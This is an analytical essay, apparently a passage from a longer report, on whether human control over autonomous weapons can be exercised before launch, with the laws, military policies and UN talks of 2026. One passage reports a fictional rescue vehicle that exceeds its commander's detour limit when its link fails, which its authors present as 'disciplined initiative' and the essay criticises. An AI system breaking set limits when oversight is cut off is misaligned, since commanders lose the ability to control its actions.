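A defender of the labels can reply that most of these ambiguities disappear once somebody specifies the action and the time frame. Cruise control seems to have two labels because switching it on and changing speed are separate actions. Hobbs and Li partly take this approach, since they match approval and supervision to the pace of decisions. They add that operation out of the loop may suit situations without regular communication. The same aircraft could operate in all three ways on one flight, for different actions.

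The table applies the reply to the disputed examples.

| Example | Action and time frame | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Switching it on at the start of a drive | In the loop |
| Adaptive cruise control | Each change of speed during the drive | On the loop, if the driver is paying attention |
| AMRAAM missile | The attack on the aircraft the pilot chose | In the loop |
| AMRAAM missile | The choice of course after launch | Out of the loop |
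| Drone wingman | An attack on an aircraft the pilot chose | In the loop |
| Drone wingman | An attack on a sudden threat nobody has told it to attack | On the loop if the pilot can stop it in time; otherwise out of the loop |
| Modern War Institute's drone | The attack on the vehicle | On the loop if a refusal can arrive in time |

The drone in the last row prompts the operator for permission but attacks if it receives no reply within 15 seconds. The operator therefore has only a veto, and perhaps not even that if 15 seconds is too short.

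Specifying the action doesn't settle what should count as one action. A general could call the destruction of all enemy vehicles in a valley one action, approve it at 06:00 and say that he was in the loop. Article 36 feared this move when it warned against broad definitions of an attack. To exclude it, the argument needs the further premise that the action is the use of force against a particular target. People who defend the labels can justify this premise by pointing out that the general's approval cannot take account of a civilian who arrives at 07:00 next to only one of the vehicles, so the attacks on those vehicles need separate decisions.

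Horowitz gives the harder case of a future missile that uses AI to look for its target and that the pilot cannot overrule after launching it. As with the anti-ship missiles discussed earlier, the label depends on whether the pilot or the missile chooses the particular target. His description fits either, so one can't label the missile without knowing what the pilot had selected.

Anyone who replies this way concedes to the critics that a whole weapon doesn't have one label and that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't mean much by itself. Wilson and colleagues propose asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. A useful label has to cover the same points. A description such as "the supervisor gets 20 seconds' notice of each attack and can cancel it" is clumsier than "human-on-the-loop", but people can check whether it is true.

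### The four arrangements and the six dimensions

The table compares the four arrangements on the NATO group's six dimensions of control, taking the action to be an attack on a particular target. "Possible" means that somebody could have that form of control when the system is about to attack the target. "Possible only beforehand" means that somebody could have it before activation but not afterwards. The entries show how much control an arrangement allows, and a badly trained supervisor may have much less.

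The human-in-command column describes a person who sets limits before the target is known and has no veto afterward. The out-of-the-loop column covers only what people can do while the system is running, because the same flight may also have a human in command. People can understand the system in every column because that understanding comes mainly from training and testing, and they keep it whatever their role.

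Under this argument, "possible only beforehand" counts as a failure because meaningful control requires the power to change the particular action. The NATO group accepts influence in advance, so it could find meaningful control in the same column.

| Dimension | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop | Human-in-command only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible only beforehand |
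| Ability to influence the system | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible only beforehand |
| Time to decide | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible only beforehand |
| Understanding of the situation | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible only beforehand |
| Understanding of the system | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Ability to predict | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible only beforehand |

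## The case that control in advance can be meaningful

Before launching an unsupervised drone, a commander chooses where it may search, for how long, and what kind of object it may attack. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that these choices can be enough for meaningful control, even over a weapon that nobody can guide or override after launch. Those who accept only in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs disagree, because the commander makes these choices before anybody knows which target the drone will find.

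Wood calls the stricter view a "ban in disguise". If a person must directly control each attack, armies could not let missile defences fire by themselves, and software that defends a computer network would have to wait for its operator. The rule might even cover weapons with no autonomy, such as those that release several warheads at separate targets.

This objection is stronger against a demand for human approval than against a demand for a human veto. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use, apart from mines, are supervised by an operator who can intervene. Someone could also accept that missile defence sometimes operates without meaningful human control and still consider it justified, because the alternative is to let the missile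 hit.

### Limits on the mission and on the target

Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

Some rules are physical. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others concern the mission, especially where and when it happens. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Using it near a building site would probably be unacceptable, but its users could send it where there is no heavy machinery, or over farmland at night, when tanks are likely to be out and farmers are unlikely to be working.

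Users can also restrict what the weapon can do by adjusting how it recognises a target. They can require matching readings from several sensors, raise the confidence level needed for an attack, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike. In soft ground a tank may cause too little vibration to register, so users might switch off the vibration sensor. Where tanks and bulldozers are both likely, they might add a camera to tell them apart.

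These precautions can make up for known weaknesses. But if the software has learned to associate tanks with mud, and nobody has noticed, the commander has no reason to keep it away from muddy tractors. Wood does exclude weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users could not know what they were launching.

### Extending a will or offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" when it carries out something a person has already decided to do. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do so. Each attack then follows from that decision, even though the soldier never saw the vehicles. The user must also be competent, which means understanding the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and set suitable limits.

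With a "will-offloading" system, a person hands over the judgement itself. Wood's main example is decision support software that recommends targets. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about the whole engagement before launch, whereas the user of decision support gets involved after the software has made its recommendation, which then influences everything that follows. If officers come to trust the software more than themselves, they may approve every strike without controlling any of them.

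On this view, an officer in the loop may have less control than a commander out of it, which reverses the usual ranking. That is a fair description of an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name, but Wood is comparing a careful commander with a careless officer. A commander who launches a drone with whatever settings the manufacturer supplied has also offloaded his judgement, and Wood accepts that, with good design and training, decision support can extend a user's will. The distinction between offloading judgement and extending will describes how people use a system, so it cannot rank the four arrangements.

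Wood also rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and forgetting that a visiting colleague has an illness that cold makes worse. He controls the thermostat even though it cannot respond to the colleague's illness, and he would still control it if he could change the setting only early in the morning. Similarly, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though in a criminal way.

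Wood's thermostat example depends on his knowing about the visit. If the colleague had arrived unannounced at noon, Wood would have controlled the thermostat that morning but not whether his guest was cold. Similarly, the shooter controls the gun but not who gets hit, which is mostly what people who demand meaningful human control over attacks care about. Wood's competence requirement seems to exclude the shooter, who cannot foresee where the bullets will land. Wood needs that stricter standard because otherwise almost any reckless launch would count as meaningful control.

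Grid square D-14 raises the same difficulty. If a friendly column takes a wrong turn into the square, its vehicles match the order because they are armoured and in D-14. The weapon would attack them, following the order exactly, although the soldier never wanted this. Wood would answer that nobody fully controls outcomes, only the processes they set going. That is true, but it means that whether the weapon extends the soldier's will depends on how well the soldier foresaw what might enter the square.

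### Directives written before the mission

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a procedure for this kind of foresight. Some systems act too fast for a person to follow, some act in large groups, and others, such as undersea surveillance vehicles, do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. People cannot reason carefully about moral questions at machine speed, so Devitt would have them do that reasoning beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive".

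The model is the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The military version would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it may operate in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and the records the weapon must keep. The directive would also state which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does.

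Before signing, commanders would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. Simulations would slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speed up a vessel that crosses an ocean at a few knots, so people could judge both at a human pace. Devitt also wants simulations to include bad sensor data and delayed messages. The commander must have real freedom to decide, adequate information and the ability to do the job. Misleading or partial information undermines the decision, as it would a patient's consent, so a signature alone does not make the commander responsible.

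Devitt admits that many studies have failed to link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few conversations cover everything that might happen. Devitt warns armed forces to take this evidence seriously, but argues that they can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

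A machine that follows a directive perfectly can still fail, because the directive's writer may have imagined the wrong circumstances. Relatives and doctors can also interpret a hospital patient's advance directive, but a drone without a radio link has nobody to do this. Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that look for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and cyber defences. Devitt says that if a particular use of a weapon that chooses its own targets is justified, there should be a directive that explains why. This is not an endorsement of such weapons.

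### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues also use the phrase "meaningful human command", but for a looser arrangement than Devitt's. Devitt's directive authorises a set of bounded actions, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander state an intent and let the machine work out the actions, much as a subordinate does under mission command. Their reasons include two common ones, jamming and speed.

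They illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A wounded soldier needs surgery at once, but enemy air defences rule out a flight, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander chooses a partly covered route from the three the vehicle offers, tells it to put concealment before speed, and orders it to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

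On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway round.

Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, because the purpose behind the order, to save the soldier without exposing the unit, mattered more than the limit the vehicle exceeded. The story shows what an intent adds to a list of rules, but the vehicle also broke a limit when nobody could enforce it. Wood's case depends on limits that hold, especially when the link fails. An armed drone that exceeded its ten-square-kilometre search area by 7 per cent to serve the commander's intent would search 0.7 square kilometres that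 he had never assessed. Wood and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, in which designers restrict how much autonomy a system takes on when communications fail, and under what conditions.

The rescue also differs from an attack in the consequences of stopping. If the vehicle waits at the tree, the soldier may die, whereas if a drone breaks off its search, an enemy tank survives for the time being. Hepworth and colleagues invented both the obstacle and the vehicle's appropriate response, so the story is not evidence that a real machine would respond as well. They say that shared understanding between people and machines is an unsolved research problem. They also say command requires two-way communication, so it is unclear how much command remains when the link fails.

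### Shells, missiles and mines

Wood's best-known comparison is with weapons that nobody can recall. He argues that if control had to be direct and last until impact, it would be inherently wrong to fire long-range artillery, launch a fire-and-forget missile or lay an anti-tank mine, and he takes it as obvious that none of these acts is inherently wrong.

The comparison refutes the view that a person must be able to stop a weapon until it hits. It is much weaker against the premise set out earlier, that somebody must be able to change the attack at some point after the particular target is known. A gunner who shells a bridge knows which bridge before firing and can decline to fire. A pilot who launches a homing missile at a chosen aircraft has the same opportunity. The ICRC similarly holds that software that navigates, or locks on to a target somebody has already defined, does not by itself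 make a weapon autonomous. An autonomous weapon strikes when sensor readings match a general target profile, so the user cannot determine what it will hit or exactly when and where.

A more useful example from Wood is a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might also be inside. The soldier controls the grenade without knowing exactly whom it may hurt. Still, the soldier chose the building, and the grenade explodes within seconds, before much can change.

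The anti-tank mine is the closest match, because it stays in place until something sets it off. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Anyone who thinks that a soldier can meaningfully control such a mine, say by laying it on a purely military road and removing it the next morning, has accepted in principle that control in advance can be meaningful. Critics of human-in-command would have to deny that the soldier controls what the mine destroys. Some people would gladly deny it, given the history of mines, so the comparison cannot settle the dispute.

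Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the weapon strikes further away or later. On his view, a shell and a drone that searches for hours therefore differ in degree, though the difference can be enormous.

### How area and duration multiply

Suppose that civilians enter a stretch of country at an average rate of 0.2 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number who enter during a release is:

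expected entries = rate × area × duration

The table applies this invented rate to four cases. The last column assumes that people arrive independently of each other.

| Case | Area | Duration | Expected entries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shell in flight towards one hectare | 0.01 square kilometres | 1 minute | 0.00003 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| A short drone release | 1 square kilometre | 15 minutes | 0.05 | 5% |
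| The commander's release from 06:00 to 08:00 | 10 square kilometres | 2 hours | 4 | 98% |
| A long drone release | 25 square kilometres | 12 hours | 60 | Practically certain |

If a commander has just checked one square kilometre and found it empty, there is a 95 per cent chance that no civilian will enter within the next 15 minutes. By the end of a 12-hour release over 25 square kilometres, the commander could infer very little from the same check about who was there. The longer release covers 25 times the area and lasts 48 times as long, so the expected number of entries is 1,200 times as high.

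Limiting only the search area or only the search time may therefore require a very tight limit. To keep the expected number at 0.05, a drone could search 25 square kilometres for only 36 seconds. If it had to stay up for 12 hours, it could search only a square about 144 metres across. Limits this tight would make many missions pointless, and a commander who wants a longer search has a strong reason to keep a radio link.

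The calculation measures how much the situation may change, not how many people the drone will harm. It leaves out civilians who were there at the start and includes people who never come near a target. If only one entrant in 500 is close to an armoured vehicle when the drone attacks it, the expected number of people in danger for 60 entries is 0.12.

The constant rate is also doubtful. People who walk in from outside cross the edge of an area, and an area of 25 square kilometres has only five times the perimeter of a one-square-kilometre area if both are square. If entries depended on perimeter rather than area, the long release would have 12 instead of 60. People also travel in groups, so forty entries may come from one bus, and a nearby battle can send a whole village across fields that were empty all week. The formula covers only civilians, so it leaves out friendly columns and enemy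 soldiers who want to surrender. It also doesn't set an acceptable number, which depends partly on the military value of the attack.

### Circumstances nobody foresaw

Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, the ICRC says that the user must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period of use, including under changes the user could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this demanding assessment is possible only under strict constraints. Its position still partly supports Wood's, because it implies that a person can do the legal assessment before launch if the conditions are narrow enough.

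People who want someone able to intervene worry more about changes that no reasonable person would foresee. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that no testing programme can predict every outcome, especially against an opponent who adapts. For example, an enemy who discovers that a drone ignores vehicles with a certain marking will paint that marking on their tanks. Devitt quotes the Prussian general Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Devitt adds that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

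Being able to intervene helps only if someone notices in time that something unexpected is happening. Just Security argues that the limits a commander sets can have more effect than a last-minute intervention, because operators get tired, receive too much information and may face screens that hide how uncertain the software's outputs are. It also suggests that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved.

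In the friendly column case, though, the commander's headquarters had noticed the problem at 07:00 and lacked only a way to stop the drone. A radio link might have saved the column where careful planning had failed. Wood shows at most that an army can sometimes do without such a link. He says he is not making a positive case for unsupervised weapons, and nothing in his argument supports leaving out a link that would work.

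### Weighing each attack

The ICRC insists that people must weigh civilian harm against military advantage in context, and cannot delegate this to a machine. Suppose the drone finds six vehicles. Once it has destroyed five, destroying the sixth may bring little military advantage, and a family may be sheltering beside it, but the commander could not have weighed either fact at 06:00.

He could, however, choose conditions in which the balance is never close. If he sends the drone only over uninhabited country and forbids attacks within 200 metres of any building, expected civilian harm may be so low that destroying almost any enemy tank would justify it. He would miss some lawful targets. But provided that the drone can recognise buildings, he has made one judgement that covers every strike his limits allow, rather than delegating the judgement to the drone.

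Meaningful control in advance is plausible at sea or in a desert, where there are few civilians and the targets are objects such as warships and tanks. It does not work nearly as well for a farmhouse that an enemy uses as a headquarters, or a van that may contain ammunition. The ICRC says that recognising such targets depends on subtle cues that a general target profile is poorly suited to capture.

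Control in advance is harder still when the targets are people, because a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC points out that the signs of this depend heavily on context. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that weapons designed to attack people would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants as well as civilians. With such weapons, the facts the commander relied on could change during even a very short release.

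### Dignity

Some people would object even if the weapon made no mistakes. The ICRC holds that only humans can recognise the intrinsic value of a life. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that humanity was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a contributor's post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argues that machines should never pick out and attack people unless humans keep meaningful control.

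Wood answers that machines do not decide anything. They run processes that people set up, so it is misleading to say that a machine chooses who dies. He may be right about the wording, but the objection does not depend on it. If a drone kills a man it found at 07:30, no human ever considered whether to kill that man.

Shellfire is a harder problem for the dignity argument. A gunner who fires at a trench usually knows nothing about the soldiers in it. If their deaths are compatible with human dignity, it must be enough that somebody considered the place and the group, and a commander who studied one square kilometre ten minutes earlier may have done nearly as much. If they are not, the argument is an objection to much of modern warfare, not just to autonomous weapons. Approving a strike after 20 seconds seems little better, since the officer has hardly considered the person either.

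The argument is more persuasive against weapons designed to look for people than against those designed to look for objects. The ICRC also makes this distinction, and one of its representatives stressed that it was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). A drone that attacks tanks still kills the people inside, whom nobody has considered individually. But they can leave the tank, if they have time, and stop matching the drone's target profile, while people cannot escape a profile based on their own shape.

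### Who answers for the attack

Control in advance may also leave a responsibility gap, because nobody is supervising when the weapon attacks. In a reply to Isaac Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that in almost every case one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows. This is partly right, since somebody did launch the weapon. But many people contributed to what it did afterwards, and each may have contributed very little.

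Suppose developers trained a drone's software only on pictures taken in clear weather and mentioned this in a long manual. A lawyer approved the drone for open country. The commander launched it there in fog, and it destroyed a tractor. On Just Security's account, all their choices are part of human control, and no single person bears all the responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues similarly place accountability with the military unit as a whole. If the developers point to the manual, the lawyer to the terrain and the commander to the lawyer's approval, an inquiry may find several small failures but nobody to answer for the attack.

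Devitt wants to tie each action to specific people. The person who signs a directive would need intimate knowledge of the weapon, and senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility. In the tractor case, these requirements should have forced somebody to ask about fog. They would not help if signing became routine, with a commander approving forty directives a week based on summaries. Devitt warns that people can tick boxes on serious ethical questions without really considering them.

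Adding a supervisor gives an inquiry one obvious person to blame, as it did in the F-18 case, but that person may have had less influence over the result than the designers or the commander. A supervisor therefore does not necessarily make it clearer who was responsible.

### What each side must show

The argument against human-in-command is that control in advance can never be meaningful, so one realistic counterexample would refute it. The best candidate is probably a commander who understands the weapon well, has just surveyed a square kilometre of open desert or sea, and releases the weapon there for 15 minutes against only tanks or warships. Wood's defenders would need tests in similar conditions showing that the weapon recognises its targets and stays within its limits when its communications link fails. They would also need data on how often such a place changes within 15 minutes.

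Even then, they would have shown only that control is possible for that release, not for one that lasts 12 hours. Wood says that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time, but he doesn't say how narrow. Without a way to set those limits, an army could cite the 15-minute case to justify a release that lasts a week and covers a province.

Their opponents must explain why someone must be able to stop a particular attack even when almost nothing is likely to change before it happens. If their reason is practical, they need evidence that supervisors catch mistakes that careful limits would miss, and the Patriot crews are a poor example. If their reason is dignity, the weapon's accuracy is irrelevant, and they must say what consideration the soldiers in a shelled trench receive that a drone's victims do not. They must also either find a relevant difference between the drone and the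 anti-tank mine or accept that nobody meaningfully controls the mine.

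## What laws and military policies require

Governments have mostly left open whether a person must be able to stop each attack. Their rules for weapons call for human judgement, involvement or control, but a commander can satisfy many of these rules by deciding only whether and how to launch a drone. The strictest requirements for a person in or on the loop are in US policy on nuclear weapons and the European Union's law on civil AI.

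### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without congressional approval.

This rule concerns judgement over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before launch, so it does not require a person in the loop. It also sets no fixed level of judgement. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators, explains that the policy requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. This is very close to the European Economic and Social Committee's "if, when and how", so the directive in effect requires a human in command and leaves the other roles optional.

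The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and geographic area that match what the commander and operators intended, and otherwise to break off or request more input. It sets no maximum for either, so a drone that searches a whole province for a week is within these limits if the commander intended it and the laws of war allow it.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers are two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

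- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, and that select only objects as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

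The exemptions from review mainly cover weapons with a person in or on the loop. The commander's drone with no radio link and a supervised sentry gun that selected people as targets would both need review. Neither weapon is forbidden, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

The policy may change soon. In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The government had not published a new version by late September.

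### Nuclear weapons

US nuclear policy has used loop language directly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress then included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. That principle resembles the positive step that Article 36 wanted for every attack.

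A new administration can replace a posture review, while the statute stands until Congress changes it. But the statute is narrower, because this principle covers carrying out the president's decision and not informing it. If software wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and the president ordered a launch in response, officers would still have to take positive actions to carry out the order, but they would all be acting on the same mistake. The 2022 promise also covered informing the decision, although it did not specify how much the humans involved at that stage had to check.

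In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding, and neither country agreed to let the other inspect its systems.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February that weapons which take humans out of the loop entirely might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

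The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The Pentagon said that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But a commander who launches a drone with no radio link counts as human involvement, and US policy allows that drone once senior officials have approved it. A promise to obey the law and Pentagon policy would therefore not have given Anthropic the exception it wanted, so the two sides disagreed about weapons as well as about whether a supplier may set conditions.

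OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced on the day of Trump's order, raises the same problem. It bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but not human control over each attack, so on a strict reading the clause excludes fairly little. OpenAI also relied on a technical restriction, under which its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons. This would make them hard to use in a drone that has lost its connection.

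### Britain and NATO

In 2013, British ministers promised human control. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is broader than "control", because an engineer who tests a drone's software is involved in what it does but does not control a particular strike.

British policy is unusually open about what could count as human involvement. It might mean supervision in real time or control through settings that people choose beforehand. Because the second possibility is allowed, Britain accepts that a person who is only in command can be enough in a suitable context. Britain opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle, and says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous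 ones. Few real weapons would fall into that category, because people are involved in design, testing, planning and launch. Britain also promises human political control of nuclear weapons at all times.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The one on "governability" calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating a system, when it behaves in unintended ways. It does not specify who or what must disengage the system, so although it seems to require a person on the loop, an army could argue that a drone meets the requirement by flying home when its sensors fail. That safeguard would not help if the drone mistook a tractor for a tank. The principles do not bind member states as a treaty would, and each state writes its own detailed rules.

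### China and Russia

In a July 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout the task, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time.

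The commander's drone that flies for two hours over open country is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. It is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it, but it lacks at least two of the five features of an unacceptable weapon, since it does not learn during the flight and attacks only armoured vehicles. If a weapon must have all five features before a ban applies, the ban would restrict China very little, because hardly any army wants a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills indiscriminately. China's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter, and is one of the strictest that any major power has put forward. It requires that a weapon can be suspended at any time, which rules out human-in-command without a radio link. China has not proposed to make this standard legally binding.

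Russia's delegate told a preparatory UN session in September 2026 that human control is important for compliance with the laws of war, but that states should decide its forms and methods themselves. Under this position, a state could call any of the four arrangements human control. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the session. China supported further development of rules at the same session, provided that everyone agreed on the mandate.

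### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in 2016 and in 2023 asked it to formulate "elements of an instrument". The mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block any sentence.

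The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft as of 18 December, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of the requirement of meaningful human control that campaigners had wanted. The phrase looks like a compromise among existing policies, since "judgement" is the central word of the US directive and "context-appropriate" had appeared in British policy.

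Unlike "meaningful", the new phrase does not imply a minimum level of control, because an army can always argue that very little control is appropriate when fighting is fast or communications are jammed. Some participants noticed the change. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a side event at the group's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The December draft was more specific about how states should provide this judgement and control. Among its measures were:

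- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself;
- a bar on significant changes to the mission's parameters by the weapon without human intervention, including changes through learning in real time;
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

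These measures amount to a standard for control exercised before launch. The commander's two-hour release already has a perimeter, a time limit and a permitted type of target. He would also need to cap the number of attacks, for example at six, and fit a mechanism to disable the drone if it failed to return at 08:00. He would not need a radio link, because the words "and/or" allow a self-deactivation mechanism instead of a person who can switch the weapon off. That mechanism would not have protected the friendly column that entered the area at 07:00, because it would not have acted until 08:00.

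The draft gave no figures for its limits and introduced the measures with "should". One of its firmer provisions prohibited weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the laws of war require. Even without a numerical limit, that could rule out releasing a drone over a busy province for a week, if nobody could foresee what it would find there.

### The expert group's final report

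The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements a "monumental result". Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome fell well below expectations and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The changes directly affected human control. Tan reported for Xinhua that US and Russian diplomats pushed to delete requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", that users take ethics into account, and that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The review requirement came closest to requiring a person in the loop. A July draft had also asked for traceability and explainability, and the ICRC had argued that these requirements, together with the rule on foreseeable effects,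 put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The Washington Post, on which Tan relies, reported that the United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. It also said that several deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive.

The word order had also changed, and delegates now spoke of "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" need not describe "control", so a government could argue that some of the control may come from software. A United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption records another narrow reading, from Türkiye. Its delegate understood the phrase as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, the report allows a commander to release a weapon and leave it unsupervised,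 within parameters that a person has authorised.

The chair also put on record that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on the weapon's capability, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have identified, from a category within which the weapon makes its own choice. This suggests that an anti-ship missile sent against one identified formation could fall outside the description even if its software picks the ship. The missile could also count as semi-autonomous under the US definition, but it would still not be human-in-the-loop.

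In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the text, despite the deletions, was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It evidently preferred a weak agreed text to another round of talks without one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members had to decide what to do with the report at a Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had pressed for a treaty, renewing their 2023 appeal for prohibitions and restrictions by the end of 2026, as The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

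Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives the best account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text in diplomatic drafts. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

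At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase had been deleted.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). So the conference neither banned nor required any of the four arrangements, and the laws of war still apply to all of them.

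The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross said it regretted the result. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention had 128 parties, but the count may include states that are not parties.

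Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside this convention. Governments have already done this to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. However, the United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties and would presumably stay out of a new one. A treaty without them could still pressure their allies and suppliers, but it would not directly restrict the armed forces of the states that objected most.

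### What the Red Cross proposes

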